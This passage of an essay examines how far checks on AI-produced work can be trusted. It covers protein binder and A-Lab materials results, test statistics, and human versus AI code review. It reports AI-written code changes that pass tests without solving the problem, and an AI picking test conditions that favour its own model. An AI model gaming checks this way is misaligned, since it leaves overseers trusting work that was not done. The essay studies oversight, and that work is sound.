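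The difference between the PD-L1 and GM2A results may come from the targets. Designers have worked on PD-L1 for years, while nobody had reported a designed binder for GM2A, so a network probably had less information to use. The two studies also used different design methods, which could explain the difference too, and these counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The success rates depend on the pass threshold and on which designs count as tested. Adaptyv classified nine GM2A designs, or 10%, as binders. The paper reports a hit rate of 6.7% because it counts only the six with a dissociation constant below one micromolar. For IFNAR2, the 44% success rate covers only designs that met the laboratory's standard for protein production. If others failed at that stage, the success rate among all designs was lower. The 44% is also based on only nine designs, and four successes out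 of nine are compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 79%.

A binding test also shows little beyond whether a protein sticks to its target. The best GM2A binder had 21 amino acids touching the target, close to the 22 the agent had asked for, but this count appears to come from a predicted structure. The measurement confirmed that the protein sticks to GM2A, but not that it sticks in the predicted way. A protein can also pass the test while sticking to many other proteins or to copies of itself. A drug must do more than bind PD-L1, and *ProteoCraft* acknowledges that its binders still need tests of specificity and biological activity.

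Laboratories that test only the designs a network approves do not learn how many good designs it rejected. *ProtDBench* (2026) can partly avoid this problem because it scores networks against existing laboratory results for a large set of designs. But its main measure is the share of *retained* designs that bind. Suppose 1,000 designs include 50 binders, and a network retains 20 designs, of which 10 bind. Its score is 50%, although it rejected 40 of the 50 binders. That is acceptable for someone who needs a single working protein, but studying how the network's mistakes relate to those of another method requires the numbers of binders and non-binders among both the retained and the rejected designs.

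*Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* notes that, after decades of refinement, computer screening of small drug molecules still has low true hit rates, and many of the hits bind only modestly.

### The A-Lab and the atoms out of order

The instrument readings in the protein studies were fairly easy to interpret. Those from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, were much harder. In November 2023 its developers reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days it had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted, a success rate of 71%. Soon afterwards Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out what he called very serious problems with the paper (Chemistry World, 2024).

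The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database that includes computed structures of compounds nobody has made. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the products by *X-ray diffraction*. Because atoms in a crystal repeat at regular distances, they scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing peaks whose positions and heights depend on the crystal's structure.

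A neural network then identified the substances in the powder. For the targets, its developers had trained it on patterns simulated from the predicted structures, not measured ones. They also trained it on simulated patterns for known compounds of the same elements. Its answer was the most common one among 100 copies of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random. The copies had all learned from the same simulated patterns, so a shared mistake in those patterns would not show up as disagreement.

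Another trained program then carried out a *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts the details of an assumed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the recipe as a success. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

The dispute is mostly about how the atoms are arranged. For Mg₃NiO₄, the Materials Project predicts an ordered structure, in which each metal has its own fixed positions. In a disordered structure, magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random. The ordered structure should produce extra X-ray peaks, including one at about 21 degrees.

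Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found that the measured pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ lacked these peaks. It matched a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The size of the crystal's repeating unit supports this. The unit measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 is about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a mixture that is one quarter nickel oxide.

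Disordered compounds are hard to predict because the usual calculations need a whole atom in every position and can't easily handle a position that is three parts magnesium and one part nickel. The Materials Project therefore represents every compound as ordered. The simulated X-ray patterns for the A-Lab's targets came from the same ordered structures, so the interpretation of the results relied on the same assumption as the predictions. The X-ray measurements could expose a mistake only if somebody also compared them with the pattern of the known disordered compound. In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the shared structures contribute to C, the doubt common to both channels.

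In some cases, X-ray scans could hardly have distinguished the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions of a lead compound containing both elements give nearly identical patterns. For another compound, containing magnesium, vanadium and copper, the clearest sign of order would have been a peak at 9.3 degrees. The A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so even a fully competent interpreter could not have found that peak.

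Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab's developers had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. They found problems with 35 of them, often more than one.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| Structure in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
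| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

The poor fits show how automated reading can fail even without disorder. A refinement program adjusts a model to reduce the overall difference between the measured and calculated patterns. A peak that the model misses may add no more to this difference than slightly wrong shapes on other peaks, though it can mean that the powder contains a different substance. In the pattern for a titanium and chromium phosphate, Leeman and colleagues matched all the unexplained peaks to chromium oxide, a common impurity. In another sample, they found two of the starting materials and two known compounds, which explained the pattern without the target.

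They also object to the A-Lab's 50% purity threshold, since chemists who claim a new compound normally try to make a nearly pure sample. By their count, seven of the 41 compounds originally published as successes missed even that threshold, making up less than half of the final powder. Excluding them would have left 34.

Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab made no new materials and at most three of its targets. This goes somewhat further than their evidence. They had no access to the original data files, so they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. Where X-rays can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, the data don't rule out the new compound either. In those cases, they argue that a claim of discovery needs positive evidence when a known substance explains the pattern equally well, which is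 sound but shows only that the claim is unproven.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This would be a fair defence of an experiment in automation, but it does less to support the claim that the automated verdicts were right.

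In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that they intended "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and analysed the other patterns again by hand. This confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and they removed "novel" from the title.

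The critics won the argument about novelty, but the two sides still disagree widely about how many of its targets the A-Lab made. The corrected paper counts 36 of 57 compounds, while Leeman and colleagues count 3 of 58. Much of the gap comes from their different standards for success. The corrected paper accepts a target even if its atoms are partly disordered, as long as the composition and basic crystal structure are right. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. The two sides could therefore agree on every peak in the diffraction pattern of Mg₃NiO₄ and still disagree about whether it was made. The corrected paper still includes this compound, as one of two further successes after people ground and heated the samples again.

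The threshold can't explain the 18 poor fits. The new analysis of these deserves considerable weight because the researchers had the original measurements and independent reviewers checked the work, although the researchers were also defending their own paper. For the hardest cases, another X-ray refinement may not be enough, and a different kind of measurement would add more than a third analysis of the same data. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition too, and suggest techniques such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some elements that look similar in X-ray data.

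### How much a run of clean tests can show

Even if the conditions, instrument, interpretation and threshold are all right, the number of tests limits what engineers can conclude. Suppose a device fails on each use with probability p, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

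(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a design passes n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. If an AI-designed drug pump delivers 1,000 correct doses in a laboratory, the limit is 0.3%, so a hospital that gives 10,000 doses a week could still see up to 30 failures a week. A single failure in the 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

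The same calculation works for a run of failures. An earlier attempt to design binders for GM2A tested 30 designs, and none bound. By the rule, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, which is roughly what the later campaign achieved with a different method.

The rule is easy to apply, but it requires tests that represent actual use, which are much harder to obtain. A thousand test doses between 1 and 3 ml would not reveal the pump's overflow when a nurse enters 300 ml. A thousand tests of one pump also reveal little about variation between pumps from the factory. If an AI chooses the test conditions, it may favour those that its own model of the device handles well, and the tests will then under-represent the conditions it handles poorly, which are the most important to test.

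Choosing among many designs also makes the rule unreliable. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 designs, each of which fails 2% of the time. Each has about a 0.23% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so we would expect two or three to pass. Someone who saw only those designs would apply the rule and wrongly conclude that they fail less than 1% of the time. A fresh set of 300 tests would almost certainly produce a failure in each of them, so held-back tests are as useful for devices as for software.

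Testing takes far too long to show that a system almost never fails, even if every test succeeds. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, engineers need about three million tests without a failure. Airliners typically have a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and supporting that claim would require three billion hours without one. This would take 1,000 aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years.

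Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993. They also pointed out that when a system has run for a certain time without failing, an assessor who started with no opinion about its failure rate can give it only about an even chance of running for as long again. Claims of much higher reliability have to rest mainly on reasoning about the design, such as the claim that one channel is possibly perfect. That reasoning depends on the specifications and models that a physical test was supposed to do without.

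## Human review as a separate check

A human reviewer may know things nobody has written down, such as what the hospital meant by its dose rule, and no tool can use that knowledge.

Much of this knowledge is local. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists problems with AI review, including incorrect feedback from models that lacked a project's unwritten knowledge. A hospital billing clerk would probably have known the medical coding rule that all four AI assessors missed in every run of Zietsman's experiment.

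People may also notice different problems than an AI reviewer does. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares 739 suggestions that human reviewers made on 240 code changes with ChatGPT-4's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements but found only 10% of the issues the people had raised. This small overlap is a promising sign for using both, though the model is old and many of the suggestions concerned code quality rather than faults in what the code did.

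Spinellis doubts that thinking differently from the AI always helps a human reviewer. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he argues that a reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake by thinking differently, but a language model writes whatever is most probable, so its faults look plausible. He also points out that programmers usually have to understand a program before they can change it by hand, but can approve an AI's change without understanding it. This is his opinion, and he offers no measurements of reviewers.

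### What people caught after the tests had passed

In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, came close to measuring what people add to an automated check. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve open-source projects, whose tests decide whether an AI agent has solved each one. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, from three of the twelve.

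The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who or what had written each change.

METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The adjustment is large because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which their projects had previously accepted. Judging from METR's averages, they accepted about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests, and dividing this by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of a little over half.

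The maintainers could reject a change for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code, or for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's standards. In their judgment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more changes than its predecessor that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality.

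The maintainers rejected some changes for poorly written code, which can still work correctly, so they caught fewer faults than the rejection rate suggests. METR found similar results when it also counted changes that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance, but this still relies on the maintainers' opinion. Nobody independently established which rejected changes were faulty.

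The conditions also differed from ordinary work. The models had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human changes averaged about 17 lines, so they were fairly easy to review. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff were the reviewers.

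The study is therefore good evidence that people find problems that tests miss. METR did not have an AI assessor review the same changes, so the study can't show how many of these problems an AI assessor would also have missed.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare human and AI reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, though on research papers and with only two cases. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent's main examples seemed hand-picked. The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

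AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it also described the examples as hand-picked. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI reviewer that recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts mostly helped by identifying which problems were fatal.

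A count of joint misses would not reveal this advantage, because both kinds of reviewer found the problems. In practice, though, readers may overlook a serious fault listed thirtieth.

The authors who graded the papers knew AI had written them, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Both papers were also bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

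### Review when output doubles

Reviewers in these studies had time to look closely. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed about 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

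The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
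| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the shares and the total start from the same period, reviewers wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes as before received no human review. If reviewers caught 60% of the faults in the changes they looked at in both periods, the share of all faults caught by human review would still have fallen from 53% to 41%, because a larger share of changes went unreviewed.

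He and colleagues did not find a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss many defects. Nobody reverses a change until they notice something wrong with it, and a pump with the wrong daily limit could run for a long time before anyone noticed. The data also come from one company with unusually generous AI budgets, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

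The problem was the total volume of changes; reviewers do seem to have scrutinized the AI-written ones. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-written changes on GitHub, the main site for open-source software, received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. People who took part often gave instructions to an agent instead of assessing the code themselves. An "approved by a human" label is weak evidence if nobody knows whether that person assessed the code.

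Developers' stated standards are higher. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written change when they were unsure about it. These answers are self-reported, and a reviewer with twice as many changes to check may find it hard to act on such doubts.

### Reading code through AI comments

Even when people review a change, they may read an AI's comments first. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI uses on every change its engineers propose. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to code edits, compared with 53% of comments on human-written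 changes.

An edit does not prove that the comment identified a real fault. Authors may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing. Codex often helps with the edit, so an AI may both make the complaint and act on it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models frequently judge correct code as failing to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. An author who trusts such a comment may replace correct code with faulty code, and that edit would count among the 46%.

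An ignored comment may still be right. The difference between 46% and 53% could mean the AI raises more false alarms about Codex's code, or that people take less interest in code they did not write. To settle this, someone would have to reproduce each reported failure before the edit and confirm that it was gone afterwards.

These percentages also leave out the faults that the AI never mentioned. On the other 64% of changes written by Codex, a human reviewer sees no AI comments and may take this as reassurance. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, so an absence of comments is weaker evidence than it might seem. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. One developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported every issue.

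Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the previously identified faults in human-written code than of those in Codex's code. This would be expected if a model has difficulty detecting its own mistakes, but the faults in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find.

AI comments can also change what a person looks for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

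Some reviewers use AI to check the AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. The comment "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code" appears beside several of the AI's criticisms. In these cases the records would show an expert's verdict, even though another AI tool had done the checking.

### What a wrong AI verdict does to a reviewer

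*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

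Comparing how readers did with right and wrong suggestions exaggerates the harm from the wrong ones, because the difference also includes the help readers got from the right ones. A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also unusually bad, though readers who noticed this should have trusted it less.

In a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

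In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

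Explanations may also have mixed effects in code review. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, showed 34 people real code changes with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each one. People agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when it also gave review comments. Adding detailed explanations within the code raised their trust further but not their agreement, perhaps because it gave them more to question. Agreement is only good when the AI is right, so these figures don't show which format led to better decisions.

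Other studies found much less harm. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in about 7% of cases in another pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, which is worrying for reviewers whose workload has doubled. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists identified most of the AI's invented details and made fewer errors overall with its help.

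These rates are not directly comparable because some count every reading and others count only the cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. Harm also depends on how obvious the AI's mistakes are. It would be wrong to conclude that reviewers simply copy the AI or that experts always resist it.

A reviewer who defers to the AI weakens the second check where it is most needed, on the faults the AI missed. Suppose an AI assessor misses 20 of 100 faults, and a reviewer working alone would find 14 of those 20. Six faults then escape both. If a clean AI verdict leads the reviewer to abandon 35% of those 14 correct findings, as the doctors did on average, about 11 faults escape. If the verdict comes with convincing reasons and the reviewer abandons 65% of them, about 15 escape. The reviewer's skill is the same in all three cases, but reading the AI's opinion makes the reviewer's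 misses overlap more with the AI's. These numbers are only illustrative, because programmers may behave differently from skin doctors.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement separate

It is not enough for reviewers to judge the design before they see the AI's opinion. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their initially correct answers when the AI was wrong. The first judgement also has to be recorded, and an objection in it has to count even if the reviewer later withdraws it.

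A strict rule would let the reviewer's first objection stop the design regardless of what the AI concluded. That would preserve mistaken objections as well as correct ones, and the doctors changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A reasonable compromise is to send disagreements to another person, who sees both sides' arguments without being told which came from the AI.

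*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically beat the AI alone. Average accuracy is the wrong measure for choosing between the two arrangements here, because an arrangement can raise it while reducing the number of AI errors that people catch.

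Reviewers should probably not see each other's opinions before forming their own, either. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice made readers less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

Hiding who wrote the design may also help. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The seniority label biased their ratings, but the AI label did not. On this evidence, hiding a senior engineer's name is more useful than hiding the use of AI. However, the study measured ratings, and a reviewer can rate a senior colleague's code higher while still finding the same faults.

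Miranda argues for **reviewing the specification instead of the code**, which would focus reviewers' limited attention on the part that depends most on unwritten purpose. None of the experiments above tests this. A fair test would give one group of reviewers the hospital's rule and the AI-written specification, give another group the rule and the code, and count how many in each group noticed that the limit applied to the wrong period. It should also include subtly weak specifications, like the one for can_arrange, since a wrong limit may be easier to spot than a missing condition.

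The last arrangement, **fault seeding**, tests whether reviewers are paying attention. A manager plants known faults among the changes awaiting review and counts how many the reviewers report. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* used separate pieces of code with four, two, two and no planted faults. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching system that inserts small, realistic faults into AI-written code so that students learn to inspect it. These are experiments and lessons, so they don't establish how well seeding would work as a routine check on professional reviewers.

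Seeding faults would at least let a company measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of the rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The company would therefore need to plant many faults or pool the results of several reviewers. It would also have to remove every planted fault before release, including those that nobody found.

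The result depends on what the manager plants. Overflows and missing checks test whether a reviewer reads the code carefully, but not whether the reviewer knows the hospital's rule, so some of the planted faults should be misread requirements. If an AI invents all the faults, they may be the kind that AI assessors already find. A manager could also plant false AI verdicts, as Dratsch and colleagues did, to measure how often reviewers defer to them.

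*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that an independent auditor choose a piece of work and test whether the people responsible for it can explain it without help from AI. If they could not, development would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

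The audit is still a proposal, and an engineer could pass it by explaining a design without finding its faults. For example, they could explain the pump's dose limit perfectly without noticing that it is wrong.
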